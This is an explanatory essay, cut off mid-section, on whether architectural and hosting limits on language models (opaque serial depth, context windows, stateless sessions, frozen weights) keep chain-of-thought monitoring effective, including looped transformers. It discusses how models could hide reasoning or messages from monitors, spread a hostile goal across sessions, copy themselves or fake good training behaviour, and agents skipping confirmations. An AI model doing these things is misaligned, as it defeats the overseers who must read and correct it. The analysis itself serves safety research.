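# Safety reassurances from how language models are built and hosted, and whether they survive learning from experience

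## What the reassurances are and what each one rests on

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from an enormous body of writing which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with little human help. People who study the risks of these systems worry that someone will use them to do harm, and that a capable system might pursue goals nobody gave it, in ways its makers fail to notice or cannot stop.

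Several features of today's models are somewhat reassuring, especially about the second worry. A model can compute only so much before it has to write something down, and it can take in only so much text at once. Each conversation starts afresh. The company that made the model chooses what it learns from and controls the computers it runs on. These features depend on current engineering and business practices, which can change, and don't appear to depend on the human character of the training text. One change in particular could weaken them. Developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own actions, and some hope to let that training continue after release.

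### One request through a hosted chatbot

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, opens with about the smallest request anyone could make. A program sends the words "Hello, Claude" to Claude Opus 5.5. Back comes "Hello!", with a count attached: 12 tokens in, 6 tokens out. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. (The counts exceed the visible words, presumably because they include some formatting that the user never sees.)

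The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that act on data in successive layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's processing units. The twelve tokens enter at the first layer, each layer transforms what it receives and sends the result to the next, and the last layer yields one new token. This single run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The serving software, meaning the programs that receive requests and run the model, adds the new token to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete, so a six-token reply takes roughly six passes. Every customer's request uses the same weights, and no request changes them.

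When the user then asks for a description of language models, the count of incoming tokens in Anthropic's example rises to 30, because the customer's program has to resend the first greeting and the first reply along with the new question. The interface is stateless by default, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests. A programmer can even write the earlier replies by hand, and Claude will continue from them. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for that company's models. Both companies also offer to store the conversation themselves, so that the customer does not have to resend it. In a finished product such as ChatGPT, the software does this work out of sight, so the product seems to remember the user's last remark. A session is one such conversation or task. It is stateless when it starts from the same weights as every other session and carries nothing over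 from earlier ones.

Resending everything works only up to a limit called the context window. OpenAI defines this as the largest number of tokens that a single request can use, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning in between. One 2024 version of its GPT-4o model had a window of 128,000 tokens, of which the reply could use at most 16,384. Text beyond the window may be dropped. Developers of long-running agents work around this limit with compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working.

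In another pair of Anthropic's examples, the question is which of three terms is the Latin for ant. The older Claude Opus 4.5, with the opening words of the answer already in place, supplies the letter C in one token. Claude Opus 5.5, with its reasoning switched on, gives the same letter but uses 32 tokens, because it first writes out some working, called the chain of thought. A single pass is enough for this question, but models need the chain of thought on hard problems. The customer sees at most a summary of it, and only on request, so in practice reading the full text is left to the host.

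Training sets the model's weights long before customers use it. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model adjusts its weights to predict billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This is called imitation pretraining when the material is human writing. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a score, and is trained to strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high one. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as one on the answer to a maths problem. During training, the developer saves intermediate copies of the weights, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on open AI, calls checkpoints. Customers use one saved copy, and the company improves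 the service by replacing that copy or changing the software around it.

An old essay, Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, lists the places where such a system can keep information: the weights, the running transcript, an outside database, and tools. Only the weights are part of the model itself, and they stay fixed once training ends. The essay considered this a defect because the model couldn't learn anything about the task it was working on. Much of the reassurance described below depends on the weights staying fixed.

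### Five reassurances

The best-known case for optimism about language models starts from human text. *LLMs seem relatively safe*, an essay from when Claude 3 Opus was a leading model, argues that predicting human writing gives a model a serviceable grasp of human values, and that a system that plays human roles looks less threatening than one built to maximize a score. This reassurance rests on what the model has absorbed. A reader objected that the argument weakens once most training rewards outcomes, and the author agreed but doubted that training had gone that far. Early writers often combined this reassurance with a different one, which rests on how the system is designed. *Language models are a potentially safe path to human level* argues both that models merely predict and that systems built from them work through readable text. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*,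 by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, relies more on design, because the agents it describes store their goals in words that people can read. Limits that come from design depend little on what the model absorbed, so a fixed number of layers would limit a network trained on weather records just as much.

Five reassurances come from how companies build and host the models.

| Reassurance | Danger it should block | Fact that sustains it | Kind of fact |
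|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded computation per forward pass | The model works out a long plan or a deception without writing any of it down | Data crosses a fixed number of layers before each token, so long reasoning has to go through text | Architecture |
| Finite context | An agent gathers information and pursues a plan of its own over a very long stretch of work | The model accepts only so many tokens; older material shrinks into a summary or drops out | Architecture, with serving software deciding what happens at the limit |
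| Stateless sessions | A harmful conclusion in one conversation shapes later ones, or other copies of the model | The software starts every session from the same weights and carries no text over | Serving software |
| Developer-controlled training data | The model picks up bad habits or dangerous knowledge from material that nobody checked | The company selects the data and stops training before release | Company practice |
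| Central hosting | A faulty version stays in use, or people strip out its safeguards | The weights stay on servers the company controls, and customers receive only replies | Company practice |

The first of these is the best supported. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue in general terms that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cannot carry out a long enough sequence of reasoning steps unless some of them pass through its chain of thought. They use "opaque serial depth" to mean the longest computation a system can do between readable steps. This is useful because people can read those steps. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recalls that OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training by monitoring its chain of thought,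 but adds that the chain of thought is an incomplete record of what goes on inside the model.

Finite context and stateless sessions work together, and at least one developer has publicly relied on them. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one that greeted the user above, Anthropic considers what would happen if something in an unusual session turned the model against the company. Anthropic argues that a single context window would very probably give the model too little opportunity to cause a catastrophe. To do more, the model would have to pass its goal on to later windows or other sessions, and it could do so only through plain text, such as code, messages and compaction summaries, which software or employees may read. If the goal reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, somebody would probably notice. Most routes to catastrophe would probably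 need at least a few days to become irreversible, so people could probably stop the spread in time. The first attempts might also fail conspicuously.

Each step in that argument is probable rather than certain, and Anthropic does not present the safeguards as sufficient against every threat. Besides a small window, the argument depends on the channels between windows carrying readable text and on someone reading it. Anthropic concedes that its automatic monitors do not cover some internal uses or any use by outside customers.

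Developers control a model's training data partly by choosing what goes into it and partly by ending training. They filter out harmful material and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. They can also drop a reinforcement-learning exercise that turns out to reward cheating. Ending training matters because safety tests describe the model as it was when tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Those results remain accurate as long as its weights don't change, but if CodeBot learns from its users, they describe a version that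 is no longer in use. According to *Era of continual learning*, a 2026 essay, almost all current techniques for keeping models to their developers' intentions assume frozen weights.

Reassurances that rest on company practice can be weaker than they look. OpenAI keeps replies from its API for 30 days by default, and keeps stored conversations without that limit. It promises not to train on API data without the customer's explicit consent. So much of the data needed for learning from use is already on the server, and a policy keeps it out of training.

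Developers also choose whether to keep hosting in their own hands. When Anthropic retires a model from its own platform, every request to that model there fails, and nobody outside has a copy to fall back on. Its control is still incomplete, because partner companies that also offer Claude set their own retirement dates. Other developers publish their models' weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names Meta's Llama among these open-weight models, and its 2026 successor adds that nobody can recall one after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

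### Learning from experience, and the test of survival

Experience-driven learning means training mainly on the results of a system's own actions instead of on human text. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, is the clearest example. Older chess programs drew on records of human games, while AlphaZero learned from the outcomes of games it played against itself. It could keep producing new data for as long as it had computing power, whereas the supply of human writing is limited.

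Language models already learn partly from experience. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains them on the outcomes of their own attempts, although at present it comes on top of imitation pretraining. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, expect experience to overtake human data as the main source of progress. Where the learning takes place matters a great deal for safety. A company can run it before release, on exercises of its own design, and then freeze the weights as it does now, or it can let the model keep learning in use.

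A 2026 position paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sorts systems into four levels by how they adapt. Systems at the first level are frozen and don't adapt at all. At the second, information builds up within a session and then disappears, as in an ordinary chatbot conversation. At the third, an outside store keeps information across sessions while the weights stay fixed, as in a chatbot with a memory feature. At the fourth, the weights themselves change. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Caution is one reason, but there is also a technical one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that current models are largely static because a network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic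 forgetting. Freezing the weights is therefore a company practice that current technical limits encourage, and a good solution to forgetting would remove that encouragement.

Testing each reassurance means identifying the fact it rests on, then asking whether learning from experience changes that fact. If the fact still holds, the reassurance is as strong or weak as it was before. If the fact no longer holds, the reassurance needs new support or has to be given up. A company may also make the fact untrue for reasons unrelated to learning, and those cases should be treated separately.

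The clearest case is the developer's control of training data, which rests on the company choosing the data and then ending training. A model whose weights change in use learns from whatever its work brings, and it is rewarded for succeeding at the job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, compares this to people whose pay depends on billable hours, who can grow less honest about how they spend their time. If the model were trained just as heavily on experience inside the company and then frozen, the developer would still control the data, so the loss of control comes from learning after release.

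*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights and an external memory, which stored verdicts on its work and corrections that arrived afterwards. With Mistral Large as the underlying model, the agent succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline that only looked things up in a fixed collection of documents, and 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks became solvable. The agent's weights are exactly those the developer tested, but its sessions are no longer stateless. The unchanged weights offer little reassurance if the memory steers behaviour badly, which can happen even when the memories are innocent. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that requests to skip confirmation on minor coding chores later led agents to skip it on simulated high-stakes tasks.

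The limit on computation per forward pass looks safe from any change in learning, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and adds no layers. An assessor can work out the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) before training, from the architecture, training recipe and deployment set-up, and ordinary post-training leaves it unchanged. The reassurance depends on two conditions. First, the agent must have no opaque memory that it can read from and write to without producing tokens. With such a memory, its hidden reasoning would have no upper limit, according to the post on continual learning, and some designs for learning in use might include one. Second, the measure counts a step as readable only if pre-training first taught that part of the model to produce output that people understand. A system that learned from experience alone, as AlphaZero did, would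 not meet this condition. Its layers would still cap the computation between outputs, but nothing would make the outputs legible.

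## How much a transformer can compute in one forward pass

A transformer does a vast amount of arithmetic in a forward pass, mostly in parallel. Each layer has an attention part, in which every position in the text gathers information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each position separately. A layer can process thousands of positions at once. But steps that each need the answer to the one before must be done in order, and the model has the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. This limits how many of these dependent steps it can do in one pass. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, could describe this kind of limit long before transformers existed.

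### Circuits, depth and the class TC0

In complexity theory, a circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, with wires that carry results from one gate to the next. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor for each gate, depth measures time, because gates whose inputs are ready can work at once. For example, adding sixteen numbers in pairs takes fifteen additions but only four rounds, with eight additions in the first round, then four, two and one.

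A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Theorists study how fast the circuits must grow as the inputs get longer. The class AC$^0$ contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a depth that does not increase with input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. TC$^0$ keeps these limits but adds threshold gates, which test whether at least, or at most, some number of their inputs are 1. For example, an "at most three ones" gate outputs 0 on 110011, which has four ones. Threshold gates make it possible to count within these limits, so a TC$^0$ family can tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones, which no AC$^0$ family can do.

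Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC$^0$, given three assumptions. The number of layers is fixed. Everything that a layer holds for one position fits into $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens and $c$ is a constant. And the functions inside each layer need only a small amount of working memory. A threshold circuit can then reproduce a transformer of $d$ layers at depth

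$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d,$$

where $d_\oplus$ is the constant depth of a circuit that adds up $n$ numbers approximately. The input length $n$ does not appear in the formula, so a longer input needs a wider circuit but never a deeper one.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The data at one position fits into $c \log n$ bits, so it can take only $n^c$ values, and a circuit of depth three can hold a complete table of any function of it. Attention uses one table to score how relevant each earlier position is, a sum to total the scores, a second table to weight each position's data by its score, and another sum to combine the results. The feed-forward part uses a third table. The three tables and two sums give each layer a depth of $9 + 2d_\oplus$, and turning the input tokens into numbers adds the extra 3.

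So no such transformer can correctly solve certain ordinary problems, such as systems of linear equations, at every input length, unless some complexity classes that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the TC$^0$ limit to precision far beyond anything practical, which suggests that the result does not depend on the exact number of bits.

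Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers a transformer that reads an input and gives one answer. They point out that it does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as a model with a chain of thought does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and $T$ written steps can carry out any circuit with $T$ gates, whatever the circuit's depth. In their construction, each forward pass computes one gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text so far, the feed-forward part combines them, and the model writes the result as the next token. The next pass reads that result as input, so the model starts again from its first layer with that gate already computed.

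Writing out a few intermediate steps adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If the model writes only about $\log n$ tokens, the number of possible texts is at most polynomial in $n$, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds by a different method that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, but that a number proportional to the input length does make transformers more powerful on sequential problems.

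### Composing a list of permutations

The standard example is a list of rearrangements. Take five cups in a row. A permutation is a rule that moves the cup in each place to some place, so (2, 3, 1, 5, 4) sends the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 3, and so on. Suppose the list contains four of them:

- a = (2, 3, 1, 5, 4)
- b = (4, 1, 5, 2, 3)
- c = (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)
- d = (1, 3, 2, 5, 4)

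A person finds where the first cup ends up by following it along the list. Rule a sends it to place 2, b sends it from 2 to 1, c from 1 to 5, and d from 5 to 4. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. A model that writes out "2, 1, 5, 4" one place at a time needs only one lookup in each forward pass, for a list of any length that fits in the context window.

Several people can do this faster by working in parallel. One combines a with b to get (1, 5, 4, 3, 2) while another combines c with d to get (4, 5, 2, 3, 1). Combining those two results gives (4, 1, 3, 2, 5), which again sends the first cup to place 4. With this method, a list of a thousand permutations takes ten rounds of pairing instead of a thousand successive lookups. A list of a million takes twenty rounds, so the depth, or number of rounds, grows slowly with the length of the list.

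Problems that can be solved by circuits of logarithmic depth, with gates that take two inputs each, make up a class called NC$^1$. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in that class. If TC$^0$ is smaller than NC$^1$, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose lists of permutations of every length in a single pass, whatever its weights. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that writing one step for each item is enough.

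Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the running result solved the task. To check whether written steps helped only because each partial answer is an extra training example, the team trained other models to predict the partial answers without being able to read them back. These models did worse than the ones with a chain of thought. The same pattern held for repeated squaring and for evaluating random circuits, two other tasks that theorists believe to be sequential. The contrast was milder for addition with remainders, which parallelises well, since shallow models could do it at moderate lengths without writing anything.

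### Conditional and asymptotic results

The assumption that TC$^0$ is smaller than NC$^1$ is, as an earlier abstract by Li and colleagues puts it, "unproven but widely believed". The conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption if the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits however long the input grows, because a single pass then stays within AC$^0$, and theorists have proved that composing permutations lies outside AC$^0$. Real hardware raises another difficulty because it rounds after every addition, so the order of adding can change the total. Li and colleagues proved the TC$^0$ limit for rounded fixed-point arithmetic, but left open whether it holds at logarithmic precision for the floating-point numbers that models use.

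A bigger problem is that these results are asymptotic. They apply only once the input is long enough, and they don't specify that length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a practical transformer might easily solve a forbidden problem on short inputs. In the permutation example, if a network needed two layers for each round of pairing, 62 layers would allow 31 rounds, enough in principle for a list of about two billion permutations, which no context window could hold. The lookup tables in the proof are also impractically large. A large open model such as Google's Gemma 3 27B uses 5,376 numbers for each position. With 16 bits per number and an input of 128,000 tokens, the constant $c$ is about 5,000, so the tables would need something like $n^{5000}$ entries.

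The theorems also concern exact answers on every input, while a model hiding a plan might need only an answer that is usually right. They still show what kind of limit to expect and why writing lifts it. Finding how deep a given model can think before it writes requires counting the serial steps it can take.

### Counting the steps in Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated the circuit depth of the Gemma 3 models. Circuit depth is harder to calculate than the number of layers, but it depends on the function the network computes, not on how anyone divides up the code. Engineers disagree about what counts as a layer (whether a normalisation step does, for example), and an attention layer does far more in sequence than a multiplication by a table of weights.

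The circuit's gates work on ordinary numbers at a fixed precision. A gate may combine two numbers, by adding, multiplying or taking the larger, or apply a function to one number, and each gate counts as one step. Adding up $n$ numbers therefore takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. The circuit must not be unreasonably large, because a giant table of answers to every possible input would otherwise make any computation look shallow. The assessor then marks which points in the computation people can read. For an ordinary language model these are the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest path from one readable point to the next.

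Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a network is infeasible in general, but an algorithm can calculate an upper bound on the depth from the network as it stands. It starts at a readable output and works backwards. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest total among the operations that feed into it, and it stops along any path that reaches a readable point. The bound is the largest total across all the starting points.

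The paper's example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its depth is the number of arithmetic steps that must happen one after another. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps), and replaces a negative sum with zero (one step), for a total of four. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't replace negatives, so it takes three steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

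Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. In 52 of them attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and each costs 185 steps. The other ten cover the whole sequence of $T$ tokens, and each costs $165 + 2\log_2 T$. Reading in the tokens and producing the output add 52 more. The total is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, where the logarithm rounds up to 17. The smallest of the four models they measured, Gemma 3 1B, comes to 4,490 at its own maximum length. Doubling the context of the 27B model adds only 20 steps, less than a fifth of one per cent, so longer context windows do very little to this reassurance.

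The 11,662 steps are single additions and multiplications, about 188 per layer, and most of them sum long lists of products, so they should not be read as steps of reasoning. If the model used each layer to look up one thing and pass it on, it would get through about sixty lookups. The number is also an upper limit set by the design, and a trained model may come nowhere near it. It is useful for comparison with what the model can do by writing. Over a thousand written tokens, the same model could do up to about 11.7 million steps in sequence, but no more than 11,662 in a row without producing a visible token.

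Other designs do not follow that pattern, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows for several of them. The last column below gives the results of their formulas for the sizes of Gemma 3 27B, ignoring constant factors, so its values are useful only for comparing rows. $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the number of values held at each position.

| Design | What can stay unread | Bound on opaque serial depth | Rough size |
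|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One forward pass | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,900 |
| Recurrent layers, which hand an internal state from each token to the next | A path across the whole text | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought, where the model feeds its internal numbers back in instead of words | All the reasoning before the answer | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D)$ | 1.9 million for 1,000 steps ($T_{cot}$) |
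| Opaque memory that lasts between uses | Everything that ever went into the memory | None in these terms | No limit |

With opaque memory, hidden computation has no fixed bound, because the model can read an item, work on it, write back the result and repeat this the next day, so each item accumulates hidden work. Counting every run of the model would give a limit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. The figure for recurrent layers may be too high. Some popular recurrent designs, including Mamba, have a mathematically equivalent form that runs mostly in parallel, and a circuit can use that form even if the company's servers do not, so their true depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

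The paper suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary dense models. This conclusion deserves more doubt than it gets in the paper, because the evidence is one untrained design with 11.4 billion weights active at a time. The paper's automatic calculator gives that design a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. (The calculator misses some shortcuts and runs about 28% above the hand count for Gemma.) But the design has only 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. At Gemma's depth per layer, a 28-layer network would come to about 6,600, so the layer count alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The calculation also used 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts design and the full 128,000 for Gemma. This matters less by the hand-counting rules, since running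 every layer of the smaller design at 128,000 tokens would add about 450 steps. Gemma also normalises its data both before and after each half of a layer, and the normalisation afterwards takes 36 of the 179 steps in a typical layer of the 12B model.

Experts sit side by side, so a developer can add weights without adding depth, and could build a shallower model with the same number of active weights. A single invented example can't show whether developers who use experts choose fewer layers.

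### Redwood's version of the measure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the variant in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* to accompany its proposal that AI companies disclose such figures. Its gates are more powerful. Each one can apply any function at all to two 32-bit values, and the whole circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer the depth is then roughly

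$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{length}\rceil + 17\right),$$

where width is the quantity of numbers at each position, length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a length of 32,768, the formula gives 1,976. Redwood's detailed hand calculation gives 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. The savings come from packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value, merging several simple operations into one gate, and running normalisation alongside other work. Since the model itself hasn't changed, a depth figure means little without the rules behind it. For secret architectures Redwood recommends reporting a multiple of some public model's depth, with both calculated in the same way.

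The formula also shows why bigger models have not become much deeper. Depth is proportional to the number of layers but grows only with the logarithms of width and length. Among open models, Redwood finds that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active weights. With training compute growing fivefold a year and divided between model size and data in the way usually recommended, this implies that depth doubles every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood doesn't know the figures for closed models but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. Depth could grow much faster in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. According to some reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

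The measure has at least one acknowledged flaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores far above similar models because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation routines of about 100 steps each. These routines add 12,200 steps to the count, but they can't contain a hidden plan because they handle only sixteen numbers at a time and contain nothing learned.

Redwood is more specific than DeepMind about what counts as readable. It requires pretraining, which may use code or images as well as prose. Nearly every token must get its meaning from pretraining, so a model that invents a private vocabulary fails. Training also may not pass corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were the model's internal numbers, because that would shape them to suit the next layer rather than a reader. A chain of thought that becomes garbled through ordinary reinforcement learning still counts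 as readable.

Under Redwood's rules, updating a model's weights between runs doesn't change its depth, because Redwood treats training as a process outside the system. If the system updates its weights many times during one run, those updates do count, and the weights could then carry information from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next without any text in between. The limit therefore still applies to a model retrained overnight on the day's work, but a model that updates its weights while it is thinking might not be bound by it.

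### What models solve without written working

A transformer's depth limits how much it can compute in one forward pass, and experiments can show how close models come to that limit. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used path-finding puzzles in which the experimenter controls exactly how many steps the answer takes. In one puzzle, the star graph, several chains of nodes start from a common source. The model sees the connections and a goal at the end of one chain, and has to name the first node on the path from the source to the goal. The natural method is to trace the chain back from the goal one link at a time. The models got no training on the intermediate links and had to answer in a single forward pass.

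Tiny transformers trained from scratch learned to handle three steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, reached seven with only a few worked examples in its prompt. So years of growth in scale added only a few steps. Xu also found that a method learned on puzzles of up to five steps still worked on puzzles of up to eight, so the models could carry out longer plans than they could discover. Xu concludes that longer hidden strategies may have to be explicitly taught or written out, and counts this in favour of monitoring the chain of thought.

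Models can solve more steps when training explicitly teaches them the intermediate ones. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) compares two kinds of training on the star-graph task. Ordinary fine-tuning, which corrects only the final answer, again produced models that could do a few steps. In the other kind, the researchers appended a row of dots to the puzzle and, during training only, attached a small extra component that had to read one intermediate step off the model's last layer at each dot. On graphs with five branches, these models solved several times as many steps as models that got the same training budget and the dots but not the extra component.

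The low numbers in Xu's experiments therefore reflect what models learn on their own when training rewards only the answer, and the architecture allows a good deal more. That weakens the empirical half of the reassurance, although reaching higher numbers requires a developer to deliberately train on hidden steps. Some developers have a commercial reason to do so, since shorter written reasoning is cheaper. Redwood discusses work from 2024 that trained models to do several previously written steps in one pass. Neither version of serial depth would change after such training, because the network has the same layers.

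Puzzles with a known number of steps are also quite unlike the tasks that worry people. A more direct approach is to measure the length of the tasks a model can finish without written reasoning, in terms of how long they take a human. Gould and colleagues published such estimates for leading models in 2026. Redwood Research thinks these measurements are valuable but hard to interpret. A model that answers badly without a chain of thought may lack the ability, or may not be using the ability it has. Training it on similar problems would settle which, but might also teach it something new.

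The newest official finding, from tests of GPT-6 Astra by Britain's AI Security Institute before the model's September 2026 release, points towards more hidden ability. According to The Stack, a technology news site, AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that Astra can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its working, and has more control over what its written reasoning contains. His summary gives no figures, so it can't be compared with Xu's step counts. It shows that hidden ability can rise noticeably from one product generation to the next, even if the trend in open models is slow.

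### Forced into text, and readable there

Two claims support the hope that people can follow a model's reasoning. The first is that long reasoning has to pass through text because no single forward pass has room for it, and the second is that people can understand that text. The theorems and depth counts concern only the first claim.

Li and colleagues' proof shows that a transformer's intermediate steps can be necessary without being understandable to a reader. The "chain of thought" in their construction is a string of gate values, trues and falses in the order in which the circuit needs them. This string does everything the theorem requires, but reading it would not reveal what the computation was for. Similarly, in the five-cups example, a network trained only on whether its final answer was right could record the running position as 2, 1, 5, 4, or use five arbitrary symbols that no reader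 would understand, but it would still have to write the positions down.

A model's chain of thought is readable because of imitation pretraining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict human text will use words in roughly their human senses, because those senses made its predictions work. They expect this to last as long as other training pressures stay comparatively weak. Reinforcement learning is one such pressure, since it rewards a chain of thought for being useful to the model, whether or not a reader can follow it. They think it is much weaker than pretraining in current models, but warn that scaling it up substantially could make the text harder to understand. Experience-driven learning would scale up that pressure.

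Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning carries information beyond its human meaning by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model does worse. If it does, some of the information was probably in the exact wording, although a model may also do worse just because the new wording is unfamiliar. Redwood Research describes the results so far as mixed. One 2026 study found that rewording can moderately reduce performance, but an experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview found that a model learned about as well from paraphrases as from the original reasoning. In another kind of test, researchers give a model a task it can only do with written reasoning and ask it to keep a monitor from noticing something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that models struggle to do so, but they expect that enough training aimed at evasion would eventually succeed,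 because transformers can in principle hide messages in text that looks normal.

Even when people can read a model's reasoning, that helps only against dangers that require long reasoning. Redwood argues that the worst plans do, such as starting an unauthorised copy of the model inside a company or performing well in training to gain power later, because the model has to develop a strategy, find its faults and revise it. A transformer can consider many options in parallel in one forward pass, but it has little room to revise them. This argument seems right for elaborate plots. Readable reasoning helps much less against a harmful act that takes one quick decision, such as leaving a known flaw in a piece of code, and Redwood concedes that models can do some bad things without much hidden reasoning.

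## GPT-6 Astra and the use of repeated layers

Nearly all the depth figures above assume that data goes through each layer once per token. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had departed from this in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was about to release. An anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", quoted by Hashim from the story, said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, the technique behind the looped transformers mentioned above.

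Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent figure in the field, wrote that if the story was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Whether that alarm is justified depends on how many loops Astra runs and how the software stores their results.

### How a looped transformer works

The Information compared OpenAI's method to that of Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights that Geiping and colleagues described in 2025. Huginn has only eight layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, a study of what happens inside the model, divides them into two at the entrance, four in the middle that run repeatedly, and two at the exit. To produce one token, Huginn works as follows:

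1. The text so far goes through the two entrance layers, which turn it into a list of numbers for each position.
2. The software creates a second list for each position, called the state, and fills it with random numbers.
3. The four middle layers take in the state together with the result of step 1, and produce a new state.
4. The software sends the new state back into the same four layers, again with the result of step 1, and repeats this as many times as its settings call for.
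5. The two exit layers turn the last state into the next token.

With 32 loops, the data passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. The model produces no text between loops. After the last loop, it writes a token as usual and starts the next one with a fresh state.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, because the loops happen inside a forward pass and any written reasoning still comes between passes. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) is misleading when it describes the final answer as the only natural-language output of such a model. The worry is that the model may need less written reasoning.

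Looping saves computing power by reducing the number of weights to store and to move between memory and processor, which is often what slows a chip down. It does not by itself reduce the arithmetic, since running four layers 32 times takes as many multiplications as running 128 different layers once. Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion weights that Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, reportedly ran about 30% faster than an unlooped model doing the same amount of work per token. Its developers used the gain to make the model larger. Kahn gives a much larger saving, 50% to 90% less computing power, from studies that compared looped and ordinary models with the same performance. Such a saving would also depend on how well the looped model had learned to use its extra passes.

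Repeated layers have other commercial attractions. A developer can save money by doing most of the training with few loops and raising the number later. A model that does more work before each token may also need to write fewer tokens. Kahn adds that partly hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output).

### How depth grows with the number of loops

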